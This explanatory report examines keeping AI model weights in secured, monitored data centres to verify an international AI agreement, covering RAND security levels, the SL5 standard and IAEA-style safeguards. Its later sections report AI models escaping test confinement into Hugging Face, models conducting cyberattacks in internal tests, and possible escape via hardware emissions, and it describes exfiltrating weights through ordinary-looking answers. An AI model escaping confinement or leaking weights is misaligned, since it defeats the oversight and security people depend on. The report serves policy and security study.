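# Keeping AI model weights inside a data centre under an international agreement: strong security and close monitoring

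## Model weights, data centres and the parties to an agreement

Weight containment is a proposed method for checking whether states keep to an international agreement about artificial intelligence (AI). A state would keep every copy of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, inside one or a few data centres that it has declared to the other parties. Strong security would stop the weights from leaving, and on-site inspectors and instruments would track what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a long survey of ways governments might check each other's AI work. The agreement is hypothetical, but it might, for example, allow a powerful model to run only for approved purposes, or only alongside software that screens its outputs.

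### Weights, file size and copies

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with many connections between them. A weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "weights" for all the learnable parameters that come out of training, so the two terms mean the same thing for most purposes. RAND treats the weights as the core of a model's capabilities, because an attacker who takes them can use the model without its developer. The attacker would still need suitable chips and software to run it, but much of that software is public.

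On disk the weights are a file, and its size follows from a multiplication:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Developers choose how precisely to store each parameter. Two bytes (16 bits) per parameter would double the file to 2 TB, and half a byte (4 bits) would cut it to 0.5 TB, with some loss of precision.

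Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in a 4-bit format. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 TB. The version that the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) prepared for its own hardware is a download of about 1.6 TB, because some parts keep a higher precision and 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. For this version, NVIDIA reduced one group of weights from 16 bits to 8, and the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 92.8%. The size of a given model can therefore vary somewhat with the precision used to store it.

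A file like this costs almost nothing to copy, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One terabyte fits on a portable drive. Sending it takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives as the typical speed of a single link at the edge of a data centre.

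Copying a model's weights produces an exact duplicate and leaves the original working as before. An inspector who finds the weights in place therefore can't tell whether another copy exists elsewhere, whereas weighing a stock of plutonium can show that some is missing. Nor can anyone recall copies once they have spread. Moonshot AI put the Kimi K3 weights online on 27 July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and people anywhere could then download and modify them. Containment can therefore work only for weights that have been kept closed in since training, so Scher and Thiergart describe it as a quarantine, in the data centre where the training took place or in a small number of others.

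### Training and inference

Training produces the weights. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, for example when somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

The two differ greatly in scale. Pre-training, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The chips must process a vast number of examples in that time and keep exchanging results so that they all improve the same set of weights.

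During inference, a language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about a short word. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe two phases. The chips first process the user's whole prompt in one pass, then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they calculate a probability for every entry in the model's vocabulary, and the software usually draws one entry at random according to those probabilities. The machines that answer requests need the weights in memory to do this. Rinberg and colleagues single out these machines because they are an obvious place to take the weights from.

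Running one copy of a model takes only enough chips to hold the weights and generate tokens at a tolerable speed. NVIDIA tested its version of Kimi K3 on eight chips, in a configuration that handled up to 32 requests at once. Serving a product to hundreds of millions of people takes a very large number of chips, but a government that wanted a model for secret hacking or weapons research might manage with far fewer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, but they concede that a leading model may not have to run at that scale to be dangerous. They doubt that power meters or whistleblowers would reliably expose a small deployment, because its power use could fall within the meters' margin of error and it would involve so few people that perhaps none of them would report it.

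Searching for the chips from outside is not much more promising. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they judge that this is too little to help much in finding a secret data centre. At the same rate, eight chips draw about 10 kilowatts. Newer chips use more power each, but eight of them still draw only as much as a dozen or so houses.

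Scher and Thiergart also considered the opposite approach, restricting nearly all the AI chips in the world so that none of them could run a forbidden model. They thought this might be feasible, though very difficult, if inference needed a lot of hardware, such as more than 64 cutting-edge chips. They thought it probably infeasible if the model could run on consumer machines. The eight chips in NVIDIA's test are newer than any they were considering in 2024, and each has more memory, so the comparison is loose, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to police inference chip by chip.

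### The host and the verifier

The host is the state that runs a declared site, together with any company acting for it. The verifier is another state or an international body that does the checking. Much of the technical literature calls the host the "prover", a term Baker and colleagues take from computer security, because the host has to prove its compliance. In their usage, the prover can be a government that answers for the private companies on its territory.

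In a treaty between two AI powers, each state would normally be a host at home and a verifier abroad. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their survey as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other. But the arrangement need not be symmetrical. In one scenario they sketch, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, China threatens war over what American developers might do with them, and the resulting agreement consists mostly of China monitoring the United States.

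The verifier depends on the host for access but cannot trust anything the host reports. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the host controls the machines' workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the verifier has only one reading from a power meter that it trusts. The host also has reason to distrust the verifier, because an inspector with a good view of a data centre is well placed to steal from it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore set two requirements for a device on the site's network links. The host must not be able to smuggle significant amounts of information past it, and the verifier must not be able to use it to extract the host's proprietary information. In their design, they try to avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust.

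They also quote the American Vice President, J. D. Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He did not reject the idea but said he did not know, because China might carry on while the United States stopped. Verification is meant to address that doubt. If one government stops and the other does not, verification can give the first some warning, though it cannot make the other stop.

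Scher and Thiergart assume that a host trying to cheat may spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating verification. It has the skills of the most capable state hackers and physical access to the chips. They also assume that it cheats in secret, since an open breach would not need to be detected. AI companies' practices are therefore a poor guide to what a state could do, because companies often choose a method simply to save money. In Scher and Thiergart's example, if splitting a 100,000-chip training run among 20 sites made it 30% more expensive, a company might well refuse, but a government set on breaking the agreement could easily afford the difference. They want verification to make violations orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They think weaker measures could still be useful, especially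 in combination.

Scher and Thiergart assume great political will, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide, yet they also assume that a state might accept intrusive inspections and then pay billions to get round them. Their reason is that the gains from a more capable model go mainly to whoever builds it, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everybody. A government that thinks the risk fairly low can want the agreement to hold for others and still be tempted to break it. Cheating on this scale is a worst-case assumption, and a regulator checking companies under domestic law could often manage with less security and monitoring.

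### The origin of the proposal

Scher and Thiergart wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. In the survey, published in November 2024, they suggested using strong security to keep model weights in a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

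A rule about how a state may use a model, such as a ban on designing weapons with it, means little unless the verifier knows of every running copy and can see that each one operates under the agreed oversight. Scher and Thiergart wanted a way to meet both conditions. If the weights cannot leave the site, the verifier knows where all the copies are, and by monitoring the site closely enough it can also know what the host does with them.

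Scher and Thiergart thought this the most promising way to monitor all inference of a particular model, and they rated its feasibility as medium, with one to five years of development remaining. MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, from March 2026, is a little more guarded. It describes monitoring every copy as a difficult challenge that may be doable if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centres. In both versions, the approach depends almost entirely on that condition. The security would have to hold against the host's own people, including the company that built the model, and Scher and Thiergart expected that somebody would probably have to monitor the security itself continuously. Apart from security, they considered the approach straightforward.

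## The argument that contained weights make every use of a model visible

Written out in full, the argument for weight containment has three premises.

1. When monitoring starts, every copy of the weights is at a declared site.
2. No copy leaves.
3. The verifier observes every run at those sites, and each run has the agreed oversight.

It follows that the verifier knows of every use of this model, and that every use has the agreed oversight.

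A government that fears a particular ability, such as finding ways to break into power grids, will want the stronger conclusion that nobody uses that ability unseen. The argument needs a fourth premise to reach that conclusion.

4. Nobody obtains an equivalent model elsewhere.

"Equivalent" here means able to do the same dangerous work, whether or not the weights are similar. Monitoring a site cannot show that this premise is true. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, designed their network device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre, but not to cover undeclared chips elsewhere.

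Together, premises 1 and 2 mean that the host may make as many copies as it likes inside the site and, as long as none gets out, every copy will still be at a declared site a year later. The computation happens where the weights are, even if the user is in another country. "Copy" has to include compressed and retrained versions, since either could do much the same work as the original.

Without containment, a host that wanted to prove it was following the rules would have to account for every computer on which the model might be running. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can show it is following rules about AI use only if there is some credible way to limit what the verifier must examine. One way they suggest is to keep all copies of the model in a few secure locations, which they call "model location control". (Scher is one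 of the report's many authors, so this is not an independent endorsement.) They introduce the idea for rules about fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning takes relatively little computing power, so they think it would be nearly impossible to govern fully once weights had spread. A state with a leaked copy could use the model without being seen and train it to stop refusing requests.

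One complete copy outside the site defeats premise 2 for good, but premise 3 may not need to hold perfectly. Scher and Thiergart think that software screening a model's inputs and outputs could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many requests and finding even one would have major consequences. Suppose the software catches only 1% of forbidden requests, each independently of the others. A project that makes 500 such requests then has a more than 99% chance of being caught at least once. This assumes that the host can't find out which requests get through, so Scher and Thiergart would hide the software's workings and judgments from the host.

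Harack and colleagues, by contrast, warn that even fairly little use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, in which case the verifier would have to examine a large proportion of all use. With the same 1% software, a project that needed only 20 requests would escape detection more than four times out of five.

### Security without monitoring, and monitoring without security

Suppose an agreement lets a country use a model to repair its own software but forbids using it to attack other countries' power grids. The model runs on eight chips, and the country's intelligence agency wants to use it for such attacks anyway.

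If security is weak and monitoring is loose, the agency can take a copy of the weights and use it elsewhere, or it can use the declared site at night and describe the work as routine testing, and either way the verifier learns only what the host chooses to declare.

Suppose that security is still weak but monitoring is close. Inspectors see every request at the declared site, and all of them concern the country's own software. Meanwhile, an employee has passed a copy of the model to the agency, which runs it in an ordinary office building. The inspectors' records of the site are accurate and complete but contain nothing about the forbidden work. This could be worse than having no inspectors if the records led other governments to relax their precautions.

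With strong security and loose monitoring, the agency has to do its work at the declared site. If inspectors come twice a year to count the chips, it can do that work between visits. The verifier knows where a violation would have to take place but can't tell whether one has. The security still helps, because it protects the model from thieves in other countries, and if suspicions arise later, everybody knows which building to shut down. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for any controlled facility, because an operator can cut the power to all its chips from one point.

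Loose monitoring can also undermine security. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who controls a machine that answers users' requests and uses it to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Somebody therefore has to check the answers to keep the weights inside the data centre, even if nobody minds what the users are asking.

When security is strong and monitoring is close, the agency's requests pass through the same checks as everyone else's, and it has no other copy of the model to use. It can still try to disguise an attack as repair work. Harack and colleagues note that the same search for software flaws may be legitimate for a defender and forbidden for an attacker, so the verifier may need to know who is asking and why. If the agreed oversight doesn't also cover that context, premise 3 will be true but not very useful.

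### The feasibility rating

Scher and Thiergart estimate that containment would take one to five years to design and implement. They rate its feasibility "medium", meaning that it needs some technical innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. Implementation might take thousands more people, but they treat it as easy, given the political will they assume. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates, which they describe as quick and preliminary.

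Elsewhere in the survey they write that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years, which is closer to the upper end of their range. Harack and colleagues give a similar timescale for the broader goal of verifying rules about data-centre computation. They judge that states could not do this today but could after five years of serious effort.

The rating also depends on the security protecting the weights from the host's own staff, possibly including the site's managers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could collaborate on the security, which would mean that the host's staff were not the only people guarding the weights.

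They include strong security for weights in a short list of measures that need work well in advance, and add that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference". For any one model, that chance is lost as soon as a copy of the weights gets out. The next model would offer another chance, provided the secure site was ready before training began.

### Other ways to know where a model runs

Scher and Thiergart consider three alternatives to keeping the weights in one place. One is to let the file be moved but encrypt it so that only approved chips could decrypt it. Each approved chip would hold a secret number, its private key, and have a matching public key, which the developer would use to encrypt the weights. The verifier would then have to keep track of the chips but could ignore stray copies of the file.

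Current hardware has some of the necessary parts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights in memory and on the links between chips, so even the machine's operating system can't read them. The hardware produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, and the AI chips release their session keys only after that report passes a check.

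However, protection of this kind generally assumes that whoever has the machine will not physically attack the chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a related technology in AMD's processors, explicitly describes a design that protects against a cloud company's control of the software but relies on the same company to keep the hardware safe. Researchers have demonstrated practical physical attacks on current designs. According to the guide, the technology is not guaranteed to stop such attacks, although AMD has begun to add some protection against them.

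That may be a reasonable bargain with a commercial cloud provider, but a host under an agreement could be the party trying to extract the keys, and it would have the chips in its own building for years. With the keys, it could decrypt the weights and run them on other hardware. Scher and Thiergart think the approach is unlikely to withstand physical attacks unless engineers harden the chips substantially. Harack and colleagues sketch one way to do that, using a casing whose exact physical properties serve as the key, so opening it would destroy the key. They call the idea speculative and don't know whether such a casing would survive normal wear.

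Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for treaties should reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, and compares this to the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That standard seems sensible for a device that counts computations. It suits a chip that holds a decryption key less well, because the weights may already be on another machine by the time an inspector notices the tampering.

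Another option is to split the model. Its layers run in sequence, each passing its results to the next, so a country could keep one crucial layer in a monitored data centre and run the others wherever it liked. Generating each token would require the monitored layer, so the verifier would know about all inference while watching only a small share of the chips. A military user could keep most of its hardware secret.

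Scher and Thiergart call this speculative, though they give it the same rating as containment (medium, one to five years). The host must not be able to work out the missing layer or train a substitute for it, yet it would see the layer's inputs and outputs each time it used the model. The monitored site would also receive intermediate numbers instead of readable text. They therefore suggest that the other sites also send their text, and that the monitored site re-run a small fraction of the work through the full model to check that everything matches.

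Splitting does not remove the need for containment either. The monitored site would have to protect its layer from the host's insiders, as it would the whole model, and a layer is a much smaller file. If a 1.4 TB model had 100 layers of equal size, the missing layer would be 14 GB and could leak through the same gap in a hundredth of the time. If the host's own developer had trained the model, every earlier copy of that layer would have to be inside the site before the scheme could start.

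The remaining alternative is to restrict nearly all the world's AI chips, for instance by attaching a secure processor to each one so that the chip runs only models approved by an international authority. One large advantage is that such controls could also block an equivalent model trained separately, so they could support premise 4, which neither encryption nor splitting does.

Accounting for every chip is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but they estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. The equivalent of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. If a state actively concealed its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites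 with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They are more hopeful about tracking new chips, because few companies can make them.

Even very high coverage might not be enough for inference. Controls on 99.9% of those 20.2 million chips would miss about 20,000, enough for about 2,500 groups of eight. A cheating state would need only one group that could run a leading model, although fewer than 2,500 could do so because many of the missed chips would be older and have less memory.

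The controls would also take years to put in place. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to six years for this approach. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most, such as meters built into chips, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Governments can do some things sooner, such as gathering AI chips into monitored facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher wrote with other colleagues, would do this, starting with the largest clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its monitoring threshold is the equivalent of just 16 H100s.

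Scher and Thiergart rank containment first mainly because they expect securing a few sites to be much easier than controlling every AI chip. Containment can also begin with the chips that already exist. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, so they may do part of the work anyway, but another country would have to be able to check it. The ranking applies to monitoring one particular model. A government that wanted to rule out equivalent models would also need controls on chips, and Harack and colleagues caution that even these can prove nothing about the chips they don't cover.

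## What strong security requires and how far it has been built

How hard it is to keep weights inside a site depends on who is trying to take them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes and set a security level to match each, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). Companies, officials and journalists have since adopted these levels as a common scale.

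| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
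| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

The top class of attacker is far beyond what most companies plan for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. That budget would cover 1,000 people at $200,000 a year each for five years, and the state also contributes infrastructure and access built up over decades. RAND warns against judging such an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, because states reuse their tools. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a cheating host might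 spend billions, so a treaty could face a better-funded attacker than the one SL5 was designed for.

RAND also defines its top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A site at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but at SL5 RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the site would stop most of them, so a government relying on containment would still have to plan for a leak.

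The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. For example, RAND puts the chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software at less than 20% for an amateur and more than 80% for the most capable state. These figures assume a typical technology company with SL1 protection.

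The 38 methods fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the access controls, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated data or networks, physical access, the supply chain, and human intelligence such as bribery. Strength against one category doesn't make up for weakness against another. If a site had an independent 90% chance of withstanding each category, it would have a 39% chance of withstanding all nine.

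The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-class operation. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement, because most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, who co-wrote the original proposal for weight containment, also leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. Its draft standard, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. The group wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is planning for a company whose models can almost do AI research by themselves and are therefore most valuable for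 work inside the company.

The first requirement is an air gap, which means the network has no outside connection. An attacker abroad can't reach the machines over the internet and must work through a person, a component or a delivery of data. The network may extend to several buildings over encrypted links, but each building has to meet the full physical standard. The public can't use a model on this network.

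Inside this network are smaller ones called weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them, whether for training, inference or studying how the model works. Enclaves run as little software as possible, since any program may contain a flaw that an attacker can use. A leading developer's code can run to billions of lines, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and nobody can check all of that thoroughly. So an enclave runs only programs that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Unfinished experiments, including those a model designs, run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

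Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, so even an undetected thief would take impractically long to extract the weights. This limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Data too large to send under the limit, such as a whole model being moved to another enclave, must travel on an encrypted drive.

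These rules would disrupt any training run spread over several sites, because the sites would normally exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that, for some kinds of training, people might carry updates on drives between sites once a day. They call this speculative and accept that such training may not be feasible.

Data sent between facilities passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one product has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar "Rule of Two". Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area has to run through hardened conduits with alarms, even though it is already encrypted.

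The rooms need shielding because a capable spy can recover information from the faint radio signals that electronics give off and the traces they leave in the power supply. Builders have to block radio signals, filter the power and leave out windows wherever safety rules allow. The racks inside an enclave get further shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

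Weights have to be unencrypted while a chip computes with them, so the chips are a target. The standard requires chips that decrypt the weights only internally, block the rest of the computer from accessing their memory, reject unsigned code and resist tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully meet it, because they depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection and NVIDIA does not promise security against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data, and current products have no defence against that. Chip designers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to request them long before building the site.

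The staff rules are meant to ensure that bribing or blackmailing one employee is not enough to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five tiers by access, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher tier. Only top-tier staff may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights. The company vets top-tier staff again every 13 months.

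But a company can't investigate its employees as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting would be good enough. This is one of their three open questions that could change the design. Another concerns outside data, such as training text, which might contain hidden attacks on the model. Under the standard, such data is held in a separate area for automated screening, and people review anything suspicious, but the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The third is whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state, even with several encryption devices.

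An appendix adds more practical uncertainties, including whether suitable chips will be available in time and how tight the limit on outgoing data should be. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether a company can meaningfully certify its own site, as the draft allows. Under an international agreement it probably can't, because a foreign government has little reason to accept the signature of the company's own security chief.

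### RAND's inference data centre

A site that only runs finished models is easier to protect than one where researchers develop new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a strategy for protecting sites that only run models, again with SL5 as the aim.

Engineers would divide the system into isolated parts, so that an attacker who broke into one would not automatically have access to the rest. They would connect the parts with data diodes, hardware links that carry information in only one direction. A diode on the inbound path admits users' requests, but nothing can travel back through it, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. Answers still need an outbound path, and a diode there would let pieces of the weights through as well.

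RAND would also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Ordinary testing can only show that the design works in the cases tested. The proofs would cover the rules for passing data between the separated parts, along with other critical components. These components should have as few features as possible, which also makes them easier to prove correct. However, a proof can't make up for a flawed specification, and it doesn't protect against threats outside the design, such as a bribed guard.

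These measures make the site inflexible, because the software is fixed, outside connections are few, and people can seldom get near the machines. An operator could not switch every few weeks to a faster program for running the model or let the model browse the web freely, and repairs to a broken machine might have to wait. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they would not suit most other users.

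Some of these drawbacks would help a verifier. Inspectors can examine fixed software once and then check that it hasn't changed, whereas a commercial AI service might need a new review every week. Limited connections also leave inspectors fewer places to watch.

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", but it now thinks operators could build these centres with proven technology. The two assessments differ mostly in scope. The earlier one also covered training, research and public products, and RAND thought that keeping a model in production at SL5 needed more research and development. The new design gives up much of what made that difficult. It is still only a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next steps.

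### Where the leading developers stand

No leading developer is known to be near SL5. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels.

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the information came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)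 adds that Anthropic acknowledged in its own risk report in August that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required.

The levels are broad, so a company can improve a lot without moving up one. Still, the estimates from May 2025 and December 2026 are uncomfortably close. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 specific controls and estimates that an organisation could put them in place in only six to 12 months.

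OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their security. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that in 2025 OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection, added biometric checks and let employees see only the projects they were cleared for. More recently, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to the Israeli news report *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet). In response to the assessments, Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reported.

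The companies' most serious published incidents of 2026 involved the behaviour of their own models. In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that confinement alone is not enough for highly capable models. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access, keeps them behind several layers of isolation and monitors them in most settings. It also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of this confinement.

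Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Two months later it raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

These incidents exposed weak confinement, which matters because a model inside a secure site could help to get its own weights out. Thiergart argues that security teams should treat AI models as a new kind of insider, and doubts that any system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely. The draft SL5 standard acknowledges that models may try to escape, but does not yet include measures specifically for that.

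The incidents are not evidence that an outsider has stolen weights from either company, and according to ynet, the *Financial Times* report contains none either. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable attackers often go undetected for years.

OpenAI's training clusters resemble the SL5 design in their isolation, but a company that sells access to a model also has to keep copies on machines that answer requests from the internet. In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. Containment under an agreement would probably mean withdrawing the model from ordinary public use, or at least passing every request and answer through a far narrower channel.

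### Whether SL5 can arrive in time

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force predicts that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, while the draft standard's target is 2028 or 2029. Meeting that target would only give developers the option of SL5, and they would then need up to six months to implement it.

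Thiergart explained in a talk why money alone won't close the gap. American AI companies employ many foreign engineers they can't easily replace, and government security clearances take too long. Strict limits on who may know what would slow research enormously, and few leading engineers want to move to a remote data centre. There also isn't time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. Thiergart thought the effort was "about three years late, but it's not over yet".

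Companies are building data centres without this level of protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. The IFP proposal, by researchers who helped define the RAND levels, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and expects them to need government support.

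Strong security seems most achievable at a small site that only runs models. Such a site needs few staff and no researchers, and RAND thinks the technology already exists. It needn't be large, since NVIDIA ran its version of Kimi K3 on eight chips. IFP recommends starting with small inference-only prototypes and thinks a national programme could develop the necessary tools in two to three years.

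An agreement could also remove some of the obstacles. According to IFP, companies underinvest in security partly because a company that does more than its rivals falls behind. This would matter much less if every leading developer had to meet the same standard. Slower research is one of the main drawbacks of SL5, but it should trouble governments less if they have already agreed to restrict AI development. However, an agreement can't make chip designers work much faster, and it creates a new problem for vetting by the host, which may itself want the weights to leak.

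A small SL5 inference site therefore seems plausible before 2030, but only if a deliberate programme starts soon. Bringing a whole AI company to SL5 by then looks much harder, and containment requires at least part of that work. The training site also needs protection, because a copy of the weights taken near the end of training could be nearly as capable as the finished model. Under the SL5 standard, all the many thousands of chips used in pre-training would have to sit in a single enclave, unless engineers find a way to train across several enclaves with little communication between them.

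## Securing a site against the state that hosts it

The SL5 measures are designed for a site whose operator wants the weights to stay there. The company running the site hires the guards, vets the administrators and decides who may approve an operation on the weights. If the host government wanted a copy for its intelligence agency, it could get one without defeating any of these measures. Two fully vetted employees could approve the transfer, as the rules require, the guards could have orders to let it through, and the company could still truthfully report that nobody had broken in.

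An agreement therefore has to protect the site against its own management. Scher and Thiergart add that a party other than the host must be able to verify this protection. Arms control offers decades of experience with such verification, though some of it applies poorly to computer files.

### Physical protection and safeguards

Nuclear specialists distinguish physical protection from safeguards. Physical protection means guarding nuclear material against thieves and saboteurs, and each state does this for itself. Safeguards are checks on the state, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for signs that it has diverted civilian material to weapons. A plant with strong physical protection can still supply a bomb programme, because the government guarding it may want a bomb. In these terms, SL5 is a standard for physical protection, and weight containment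 also needs safeguards.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the agency's tools, including its inventories. A plant's operator lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA compares the list with what inspectors find. The underlying calculation is a simple balance for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

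The answer should be close to zero, allowing for measurement error. If it is clearly higher, somebody may have lost or diverted material.

Inspectors can't keep weighing everything, so between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A seal is hard to open and close again without leaving a trace, though it doesn't stop anyone from opening the container. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nobody moving the container, inspectors can assume that the contents haven't changed since they last measured them. This "continuity of knowledge" allows a small inspectorate to monitor many sites. By the IAEA's count, a core group of about 275 inspectors covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals.

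Some monitoring instruments are installed when a plant is built. Operators refuel Canada's CANDU reactors with the reactor running, in an area inspectors can't enter. Whitlock recounts that from the late 1970s engineers therefore included monitors and counters in the standard design to record the fuel as it leaves the core and travels to the storage pool.

Seals, cameras and built-in instruments would all be useful in a data centre. A material balance would not reveal whether the host had copied the weights, because copying leaves the closing stock unchanged and the calculation still comes to zero.

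A failure of the seals or cameras is much more serious for model weights than for plutonium, because weights can be copied while the original stays in place. If a camera above a plutonium store fails for a night, inspectors can weigh the plutonium in the morning and resume monitoring. No measurement could rule out that weights were copied during a similar failure, and that doubt would remain for as long as the model matters.

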